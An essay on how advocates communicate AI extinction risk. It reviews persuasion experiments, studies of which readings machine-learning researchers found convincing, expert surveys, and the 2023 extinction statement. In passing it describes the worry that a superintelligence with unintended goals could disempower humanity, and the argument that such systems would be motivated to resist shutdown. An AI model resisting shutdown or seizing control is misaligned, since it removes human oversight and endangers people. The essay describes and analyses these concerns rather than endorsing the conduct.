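# Style and substance in advocacy about AI risk

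## The dispute over presentation and how persuasion is studied

Advocacy about AI risk tries to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that governments and companies should act before it does. Advocates agree on much of the warning but disagree about how to deliver it. Some think they should offer only a sound argument, stated plainly. Others think most listeners never consider the argument, because they have already decided whether to listen based on the speaker, the wording or the setting.

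The warning concerns existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Advocates usually argue that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. They warn that a superintelligence with other goals could push people aside or kill them, and that people might be unable to stop it.

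Advocates differ over how likely this is and what to ask for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that moved from technical research into policy and communications, holds one of the strongest positions. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says it aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide, because it believes nothing less will save humanity.

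The audiences differ too. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), Thane Ruthenis lists three that advocates had mostly addressed: machine-learning researchers, who want scientific support for the claims; American policymakers, who want popular or expert backing before they champion a cause; and interested internet readers. MIRI gives priority to policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, particularly those with national security experience, and the general public, whom elected officials want to please. MIRI also keeps writing for technical readers, partly because only they can hold its arguments to a high standard.

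Many people in these audiences have barely encountered the subject. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from July 2026, gives its author's guess that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The post also gives firmer evidence from a count of 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, only one of which mentions "takeover".

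### Two meanings of "style over substance"

Substance here means the reasons and evidence someone offers for a claim about AI risk. Style means everything else that shapes how people receive the claim: delivery, dress, tone, wording, story, production, and the choice of messenger (the person or organization the audience sees as the source).

"Style over substance" can describe advocacy that uses presentation to get a sound argument across, or advocacy in which presentation has replaced the argument. In the first case, an advocate might cut the jargon, find a better example, buy a decent microphone and send a speaker the audience will listen to. Listeners come away able to repeat the argument or object to it. In the second case, they come away worried because the speaker was famous or the music was ominous, but can't say why the worry is justified. Much of the dispute arises because people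 who object to polish tend to be thinking of the second case, while its defenders tend to be thinking of the first.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing the argument with a bad one and changing nothing else. If the message is just as persuasive, people were not being persuaded by the argument. Psychologists have run nearly the same test on other topics. Some techniques, such as framing, are still hard to classify. Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to put first, such as extinction, jobs or children. This is partly a matter of style, but it also determines which reasons a listener weighs.

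### The case for letting the argument speak

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI whose own dress and manner later became part of the dispute, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that a speaker's standing should matter little once listeners have the full argument. The essay is about reasoning in general. In its example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, make equally surprising claims about rocks without giving reasons. A listener should believe Barry more. But if both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, Barry's fame adds almost nothing, because it was only a sign that a good case probably existed, and the listener now has the case.

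The term "screening off" comes from probability theory, and Yudkowsky explains it with a sidewalk. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is slippery with a probability of 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and the further news that it is night changes nothing, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Yudkowsky draws the same kind of chain for belief. Truth tends to produce good arguments, and good arguments tend to produce belief among experts. For a person who knows the argument, the expert's opinion then adds no information about the truth:

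P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky attaches conditions to this. The listener must be able to follow the argument; otherwise technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and the listener has to rely on the speaker to believe them. Even a capable listener cannot ignore authority entirely, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some inferential steps take decades of experience to judge. These conditions matter a great deal for AI risk, because most lawmakers and nearly all of the public cannot check the technical claims. Yudkowsky is also describing how a person ought to reason, rather than predicting how an audience will.

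Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reached a similar distrust of technique by a different argument. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) replies to writers who had concluded, after Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, that facts do not persuade people and should give way to narrative and emotion. Alexander asks whether each method works better for people who are right. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Rhetoric worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Alexander calls such methods symmetric weapons and thinks that anyone who relies on them can at best "win by coincidence". He considers logical debate asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side with the truth can bring better evidence.

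The good conditions for debate are demanding. Both people must want the conversation, respect each other, stay on the subject and have no crowd cheering them on. Alexander admits that this kind of debate is slow, produces only partial victories and does not scale. He also says people should use symmetric weapons, if only because their opponents will, so long as they do not mistake them for a long-term solution. His argument therefore allows people to make a polished documentary about AI, but not to treat its success as a sign that they are right.

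MIRI adds a tactical reason. Advisers had told its communications staff to be more diplomatic, so that they would build credibility and not lose it by seeming weird. MIRI declined, arguing that other organisations already take the diplomatic approach and that a watered-down message cannot motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants. It also argued that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and "know when they're being manipulated". MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* describes the resulting rules, the first of which is not to mince words, and acknowledges that they go against common public relations norms.

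How often audiences notice polished messaging and hold it against the speaker is an empirical question, which MIRI has answered by judgement. Its strategy cites no comparison of blunt with diplomatic wording, and MIRI concedes that the effect of its various channels is hard to measure. MIRI also cares about presentation. It wants to hire people with "top-tier communications skills" who also know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments, and it has mapped how someone might hear of the issue on a talk show, look up the website and later subscribe to a newsletter. Its bluntness is also a choice of style, made because MIRI thought it had the best chance of working.

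### The case for fitting the message to the audience

Ruthenis shares MIRI's fear but thinks that advocates have been making their case badly and in the wrong places. Ruthenis calls the arguments then being made in the usual venues "tone-deaf, irrelevant, and impotent". This diagnosis relies on a distinction between persuasion and framing from Harris (2021), *Effective Strategies for Changing Public Opinion*, a literature review for the Sentience Institute about how social movements sway the public. Persuasion tries to give people new beliefs or change the ones they have, while framing changes how much weight they give to their existing beliefs. As Ruthenis summarises the findings, persuasion works poorly on people who already know a field well, and framing works better the more they know.

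Ruthenis argues that advocates should focus on newcomers, and that the first attempt to persuade someone counts most, because a failed one leaves the listener better informed and harder to convince. Ruthenis therefore wants advocates to reach the general public through comedians, newspapers and podcasts with a broad audience, and worries that small protests might make "those crazy fringe protestors" a person's first contact with the idea. Researchers, politicians and technology enthusiasts have already heard the arguments, and Ruthenis thinks talk of safety and pauses makes advocates look like timid opponents of technology. For these groups, Ruthenis suggests presenting the current way of building AI as a losing bet and an obstacle to a far better future for humanity. Ruthenis offers this idea reluctantly and expects most attempts at it to be received badly.

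The weak point is the claim that nearly all researchers who care have already made up their minds. The post cites no survey to support it, and one reply objected that machine-learning researchers constantly revise their views as the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. Expectations should also be modest, because Harris's review found that direct attempts to change attitudes tend to have small or very small effects. Some of Ruthenis's suggestions also go beyond presentation. One is to ask the public who would control a superintelligence if somebody could control it, without mentioning the danger that nobody could. That question may well stir people, but it is a different argument from the one about extinction.

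Other advice from people who work in AI-risk communications concerns the messenger. They say that an expert who speaks in public depends on credibility, while an influencer depends on popularity and has an audience that wants opinions on everything. They warn that an expert who posts about an unrelated political fight loses listeners on the other side, gives opponents an easy attack, and helps turn AI risk into one party's issue. They advise experts to say instead that such questions lie outside their field. Critics reply that audiences are good at guessing the politics a speaker leaves out, and that carefully neutral experts have had little success lately on climate or vaccines. Both sides assume that listeners judge the speaker along with the argument, and psychologists have spent decades studying when this happens.

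### Two routes to persuasion

The most influential account of persuasion is the two-route model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, or the elaboration likelihood model. It starts from the fact that people meet far more messages than they could examine. According to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, how they handle a given message depends on motivation and ability. In the central route, a listener who cares about the issue and can follow the discussion goes through the arguments, thinks of points for and against, and forms an attitude that reflects the balance of those thoughts. In the peripheral route, a listener who lacks the motivation or the ability forms an attitude from cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert, is pleasant, or seems to have many reasons.

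The model therefore predicts that argument quality matters most to people who are motivated and able to think, and cues to everyone else. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the part about motivation on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording, in the same man's voice, arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. The experimenters divided the students in half on each of three factors. Students learned that the change might come either the following year, so that it would affect them, or in ten years. They believed that the recording drew on a report by either a high-school class or a national commission under a Princeton professor. They heard either eight strong arguments, with statistics and data, or eight weak ones, such as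 the story of a friend who took a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The table gives the average attitude in each group on a standardised scale, where higher scores are more favourable to the exam. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| Timing and arguments | Expert commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
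| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The arguments mattered greatly and the source hardly mattered when the exam would affect the students themselves, but the pattern tended to reverse in the ten-year condition, when it would affect only their successors. In that condition, students given weak arguments from the commission favored the exam more than those given strong arguments from the high-school class, although a gap of that size between two groups this small could be chance. The ten-year result comes close to showing that presentation can take the place of argument, since attitudes barely changed when the prestigious source gave bad reasons instead of good ones.

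Other details of the experiment support those who favour relying on argument. Only two groups ended up significantly more favourable than the students who had heard nothing, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam due the next year. No group that relied on the source alone moved reliably above that baseline. Strong arguments also did more than a prestigious attribution to make the source seem credible. On an 11-point scale, they raised its rated qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6, while the attribution raised them from 5.7 to 6.8. In an earlier review of the field, Petty, Cacioppo and Robert Cialdini had concluded that attitudes formed by the central route tend to last longer and to predict behaviour better.

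The model implies that people who think superintelligence is far off will rely on cues, like the student who hears about an exam ten years away. If advocates convince them that it could arrive within a few years, they should pay closer attention to the advocates' reasons. Good reasons should then become more persuasive, and poor ones should damage the advocates' case more than before. However, a frightened legislator without the background to assess a technical claim has the motive to scrutinize it but not the ability, and will still have to decide whom to trust.

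This also bears on Ruthenis's split between newcomers and specialists. Knowledge makes people better able to weigh an argument, which may help advocates whose arguments are sound, but it also gives people objections and a settled opinion to defend. Whether experts are the best or worst audience for an argument probably depends on whether it is new to them and survives their objections.

Arguments counted as "strong" in the experiment if they had drawn mainly favourable thoughts from people in a pretest, and a false argument can do that if listeners do not notice its flaws. The central route therefore does not guarantee Alexander's asymmetry. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a rival theory with one route instead of two, which fits more easily with Yudkowsky's treatment of authority and argument as the same kind of evidence. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*,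 judged the wider literature to be fragmented, "with few generalizable findings".

### Source credibility and the sleeper effect

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience believes the messenger to be. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) describes competence as the perceived ability to make valid statements and trustworthiness as the perceived willingness to pass on correct information. An audience might rate an AI company's chief executive high on competence and low on trustworthiness.

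In the classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on current controversies: whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close movie theaters. Each article carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% did. The students stated their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterward, and again four weeks later without warning.

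Immediately after reading, opinion had moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was not. The students had learned the same facts either way, about 3.3 correct answers out of four, so they had understood the distrusted article but were less often persuaded by it. The source also affected how they judged the reasoning. Among readers who already agreed with the article, 71.7% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it was attributed to a trusted source, against 51.2% when it was attributed to a distrusted one.

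After four weeks the gap had closed, with a net change of roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. An earlier study of army films, by Hovland and two other colleagues, had found opinion changes that grew with time and had named this the sleeper effect. In Hovland and Weiss's explanation, people forget the content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but they soon stop thinking of the distrusted source when they recall the content, so they no longer have that reason to doubt it.

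The main comparison includes only the 61 students who came to all three sessions, and the effect varied by topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer persuaded a net 36% of readers and *Pravda* a net 0%. On movie theaters, a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. The study also had no neutral source, so it cannot show whether the effect came from trust in one source or distrust of the other.

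Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a communicator and a position are so closely tied that people think of both together. This matters for AI risk because a legislator who reads a warning from a little-known group may forget the group and remember the warning, but may always connect a prediction of doom with a campaigner known mainly for making it.

### Likable speakers and charisma

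Charisma is a speaker's power to hold and move an audience through manner and emotional appeal. Chaiken (1980) tested one part of it, likability, in two experiments. In one, a likable or an unlikable communicator gave people either two or six arguments. People with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. People without a stake changed their opinions more for the likable communicator, and the number of arguments made no difference. In the other experiment, people without a stake were persuaded more by one argument from a likable communicator than by five from an unlikable one. People with a stake were persuaded more by the five arguments, but only slightly.

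So charm had its largest effect on the people who had least reason to think, as the two-route model would predict. But the result is weaker evidence about careful thought than it appears, because, as Petty and colleagues pointed out, the number of arguments can itself work as a cue. A listener may notice that there are many reasons without examining any of them. They therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied the quality.

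Likability is also a narrow measure of charisma. A speaker can be hard to like and still keep an audience's attention, and some of the people who warn about AI have followers who find their intensity convincing in itself. Chaiken's experiments do not show what voice, timing and emotional force add. They also cannot measure how charismatic speakers get people to listen in the first place, because the participants are already listening.

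### What counts as success

A message about AI risk can succeed in at least five ways. It can win attention, so that people watch, read or share it. It can change belief, so that more people think the danger is real or likely. It can raise concern, so that people worry more about the danger or rank it higher among others. It can increase support for a policy, such as a treaty or a halt to training. And it can lead to action, as when people vote, donate, call a representative, change jobs or sign a bill.

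A person can complete one step without completing the next. The Yale students read the distrusted articles attentively and learned the facts, but mostly kept their old opinions. In Missouri, the number of arguments students could recall was almost unrelated to how far they agreed. Someone may believe that extinction is possible and go months without thinking about it. Ruthenis interprets American polls this way, as showing that people broadly agree AI is a threat but think about it only when asked. A worried person may also doubt that a treaty could work, and someone who supports the treaty may never write to anybody about it.

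The last gap has appeared in research on climate change. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, describes a 2026 megastudy, an experiment that compares many messages at once on a large sample. The messages changed attitudes but not donations. One message about scientific consensus was effective at changing beliefs but made people less willing to do something costly.

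Which of these outcomes researchers can see depends on how they measure an effect. In a before-and-after survey, they question the same people before and after a message, usually with no comparison group, so some of the change may come from a wish to please the questioner. In a randomised survey experiment, they assign people by chance to different messages and compare their answers, which isolates the message's effect on what people say. Both methods rely on people who have agreed to take part, what Hovland and Weiss called a "captive audience", so neither can show whether anyone would have chosen to watch. View counts can show that millions of people pressed play, but not what they believed when the video ended.

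## What machine-learning researchers made of different readings on AI risk

Machine-learning researchers can judge technical claims about AI better than almost anyone else. If the two-route model holds for them and they care about the question, they should weigh the arguments in a text about AI risk and pay little attention to who wrote it. In 2022 Vael Gates, who had been interviewing AI researchers about their views, and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, had a small group of machine-learning researchers rate eight introductions to AI risk.

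### The 2022 reading study

Gates and Burns (2022) described their study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, as a pilot. They approached a random selection of people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, and paid those who took part. Everyone had the same items in the same order, over seven sessions with suggested times totalling three and a half hours. Some were recorded talks, which people could watch or read as transcripts. Between 28 and 30 people rated each item. Several titles mention alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

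| Overall place | Author and title | Author's background | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | Machine-learning professor | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Interviewer of AI researchers | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Professor working on language models | 1 |
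| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | OpenAI researcher | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | AI professor and textbook author | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* | Former OpenAI researcher | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | Analyst at a grantmaking foundation | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Philosopher at the same foundation | 3 |

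The order combines seven-point ratings of how much people liked an item, agreed with it and found it informative. Steinhardt's blog posts came first on all three. Carlsmith's talk came last on liking and informativeness, and tied with Cotra's essay for last on agreement. Cotra's essay did better on informativeness, roughly level with the items by Russell and Schulman, so readers seem to have learned something from it even though they did not much agree with it.

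In written comments, respondents asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fears, and they wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative". Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written for their own field, usually by its members. Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano were favourites among effective altruists, whose movement supports much of the work on AI safety, and Gates and Burns also thought highly of all three. They recommended that advocates produce more short technical primers and more lists of problems researchers could start on immediately.

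### Whether the manner of writing explains the ratings

The ranking is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Counting Christiano, five of the eight authors were AI researchers, and they placed first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth. If the eight items had landed in a random order, the five insiders would have done at least that well about one time in five. Some of the gaps are small too. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one reader of the study calculated that a difference of that size would arise by chance 29% of the time if people really liked the two equally. (The calculation treats the raters as two separate groups. The same people rated both items, so a paired test would have been more suitable.)

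A bigger problem is that the readings made different claims. Commenters on the version posted to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and spend little time on the danger. Steinhardt mainly argues that AI systems change in kind as they grow, which few researchers would dispute. Carlsmith and Cotra argue most directly that AI could lead to catastrophe, and they came last. Researchers may have disagreed with them, in which case a more technical style would have helped only a little. One commenter observed that an article that didn't mention AI risk could have won. Gates agreed that the readings differed in content as well as presentation and said that the post should have emphasized this more.

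The order of reading may also have mattered. Carlsmith's talk was the first long argument for existential risk that people encountered, and it came straight after Steinhardt's posts, so people may have raised objections to it that they would otherwise have raised to Cotra's essay. The authors' names were visible throughout, and another commenter suspected that the complaints about speculation and philosophy were really about status, because people call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. The commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, so that a well-known machine-learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers for such a test, but thought it "pretty true" that status was important, based on these results and many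 anecdotes.

Gates and Burns also did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. Gates had no data to confirm or refute one commenter's guess that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but would at least learn from Gates's talk that alignment is a real field and what its basic arguments are.

To isolate style, an experimenter would have to write up one argument in two ways, for example as a technical note and as a philosophical essay, with the same claims, evidence and length. Half the copies of each would carry an insider's name and half an outsider's, and each participant would get one copy at random. Participants would state their beliefs before reading, afterwards and some weeks later, and a comparison group would read something unrelated. Adding a version with deliberately weak evidence, as Petty and colleagues did with their exam proposal, would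 show whether an insider's name could make a poor argument persuasive. This would take many more people than Gates and Burns had. If ratings varied as much as they did in 2022, reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 200 readers for each version.

The results also started an argument about whether advocates should act on them. One commenter proposed opening with ideas nobody in the field would dispute and letting researchers work towards the alarming ones themselves. Another found this frightening and called it "incredibly symmetric", in Scott Alexander's sense. The first replied that directing people's attention to a topic is more honest than pushing them towards a chosen conclusion, because it leaves them free to reach a different one. That defence is reasonable if the advocates say openly where they think the ideas lead. A researcher who later finds out that the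 mild introduction was the first stage of a plan has good reason to feel manipulated.

### What Gates heard in interviews

Gates's interviews, held in February and March 2022, give a better idea of what researchers objected to. Gates spoke with 97 people, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers eleven of the conversations, Gates describes contacting people by cold email, paying them, and talking with them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

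Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point that it was valid. But 58 said at some point that the first argument was invalid, so at least 16 people called it both valid and invalid within the hour.

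Researchers who rejected the argument about alignment mostly expected developers to handle the problem through normal engineering, by solving it as they went along, catching failures in testing, or avoiding objectives that led to them. Others thought that alignment did not need to be perfect, or that humans have alignment problems too. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that designers would not build in an incentive to avoid it and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse. These are claims about how AI development works, so advocates can answer them only with evidence about it.

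Some researchers' views shifted. Thirty people said at some point that AI with broadly human abilities would never arrive, and nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates asked 58 people at the end whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said they had, though Gates tended not to ask anyone who seemed frustrated. Five to six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work.

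In the follow-up, Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved. About 60% of those who had not accepted the argument about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect, against 45% of those who had, so the effect cannot have been simply agreement with Gates. Thirteen people had said they might like to work on alignment, but none of them later reported doing anything new. There was no comparison group, and people were answering the person who had interviewed and paid them. Still, half of the respondents thought the interview had a lasting effect, and a private conversation with a willing partner is close to what Alexander considered good conditions for debate.

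### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

All of this happened before most people had used a chatbot. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether experts who dismiss the risk had ever encountered the arguments for it. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field reached most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship.

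Among these experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain others, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. (Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate such risks.

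People who knew the concepts tended to worry more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field took this to mean that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and recommended that advocates begin by explaining the basic concepts.

The relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. It barely correlated (0.09) with the belief that researchers should be concerned. The safety researchers probably produced some of the pattern, since they know the vocabulary and worry a great deal. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Many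 of Gates's interviewees rejected the basic arguments even after hearing them explained at length.

Unlike Gates and Burns, Field also ran an experiment in which the survey software randomly assigned each person one of four short passages, and people rated their beliefs before and after reading. One passage was from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which had come fifth in 2022. Another was by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about several technologies, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

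Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but none of the passages changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount. One respondent wrote of the passage they had read: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could have reliably detected only a large difference between passages. The result still shows that approval is a poor substitute for persuasion, since experts can rate an eminent colleague's text above the others and keep their opinions.

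### Experts' views since then

How worried experts appear depends heavily on the question. In its *FAQ* on a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, AI Impacts reported a median estimate of 5% for an outcome like human extinction, and 10% on one of the wordings. A team at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, counted existential risk in 3.4% of 3,718 answers, alignment or control in 4.0%, hype in 5.1% and malicious use in 10.6%. Karanam presented this as a correction to headlines about doom, but the two surveys are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda.

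Researchers closer to the most advanced systems seem more concerned. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Two participants disliked the term "intelligence explosion", but most discussed the idea without difficulty. The sample leaned towards people interested in the topic, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations.

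In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey question was about policy, so the result does not show how far their estimates of the danger have risen since 2023.

### Whether membership of the field is a cue

Belonging to the field could have helped an author in 2022 in two ways. Readers might have trusted a colleague's name, or colleagues might have written better texts for this audience, with evidence that researchers accept and problems they recognise. The second explanation fits some of the details better. Russell, probably the most eminent author on the list, came fifth. Gates, an outsider, came second with a talk that reported what the readers' peers had said and so dealt with objections the readers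 were likely to have.

The author's name may still have mattered, because it can change how good the reasoning looks, as it did for Hovland and Weiss's students. A researcher who calls Carlsmith speculative may have found a flaw in his argument or may be reacting to the fact that he is a philosopher. Showing researchers the same readings with the authors' names swapped would separate these two explanations.

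Advocates now have many more insiders to call on. Schulman, whose essay came fourth, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has among its authors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected figures, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Researchers who asked in 2022 to hear from people like themselves can now do so. If they now find the warnings more convincing, the names may be part of the reason, but the authors also know more about the systems, and the systems have become far more capable.

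## The 2023 extinction statement and the Munk debate

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried to change the public conversation with a list of names and almost no argument. Its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not explain how AI could cause extinction or propose a way to prevent it. Three weeks later, in Toronto, two scientists who believed in the danger debated two who didn't, so the audience had to choose between experts.

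### Names without an argument

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had recently taken a different approach. In March 2023 it published an open letter of several hundred words. The signatories wanted AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. One reason they gave was that companies were racing to build systems that even their makers could not reliably control. The request was narrow, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that nobody had to withdraw a system already in use.

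*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. They included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but few people from the leading AI companies. A detailed request gives people more to object to. Someone could believe AI was dangerous and still refuse to sign because they thought six months was pointless or a pause was unworkable.

The Center kept its own statement short to avoid this problem. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, *New York Times*). He thought that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. He also wanted to correct the belief, common even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" were worried.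 Many people had expressed concern in private, and he described the statement as a "coming-out" for some of the industry's leaders.

The Center's preamble to the statement mentions a related aim, to create "common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too. A researcher may keep quiet about a worry for fear of looking foolish to colleagues who are keeping quiet about the same worry, and a public list of names can end the silence. In its forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the Center also hoped to bring extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. (The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out.)

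More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, and the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, as did a former president of Estonia. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

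A list like this can make a subject respectable, but it is harder to use as evidence about extinction. In Yudkowsky's account of authority, an expert's opinion matters because it suggests that a good argument exists. Readers of the statement could conclude that there probably was one, but they had to look elsewhere to find it. The wording that allowed so many people to sign also made it hard to tell what they agreed on, since a signatory could have put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, or expected the danger in five years or fifty. People who know how to build neural networks may also be no better than others at predicting what governments and companies will do with them.

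The company executives' signatures drew a different criticism, that the statement was marketing. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) observed that the list read like a "who's who" of the leaders building the technology. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who opposed the motion in Toronto, told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that it was "great marketing" for a company to call its own system powerful enough to destroy humanity. This is a reasonable suspicion about Altman, but a poor explanation of why Hinton signed, since he had just left Google to speak more freely. If the Center had listed only academics, it would have avoided the charge of marketing but lost the surprise of seeing rival executives warn about their own products. The experiments on messengers discussed later address how audiences respond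 to such warnings.

### The response from the press and governments

Reporters mostly treated the signatories as the news, since the Center had given them little else to report. Roose's headline was about industry leaders, and his article described their odd position of warning about a technology they were "furiously racing" to build. He also noted that researchers who predict large disruptions "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Two weeks later Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported a survey of business leaders alongside LeCun's view that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". Chief executives generally have no special knowledge of AI, so by this point the coverage had moved some way from the expertise the Center had relied on.

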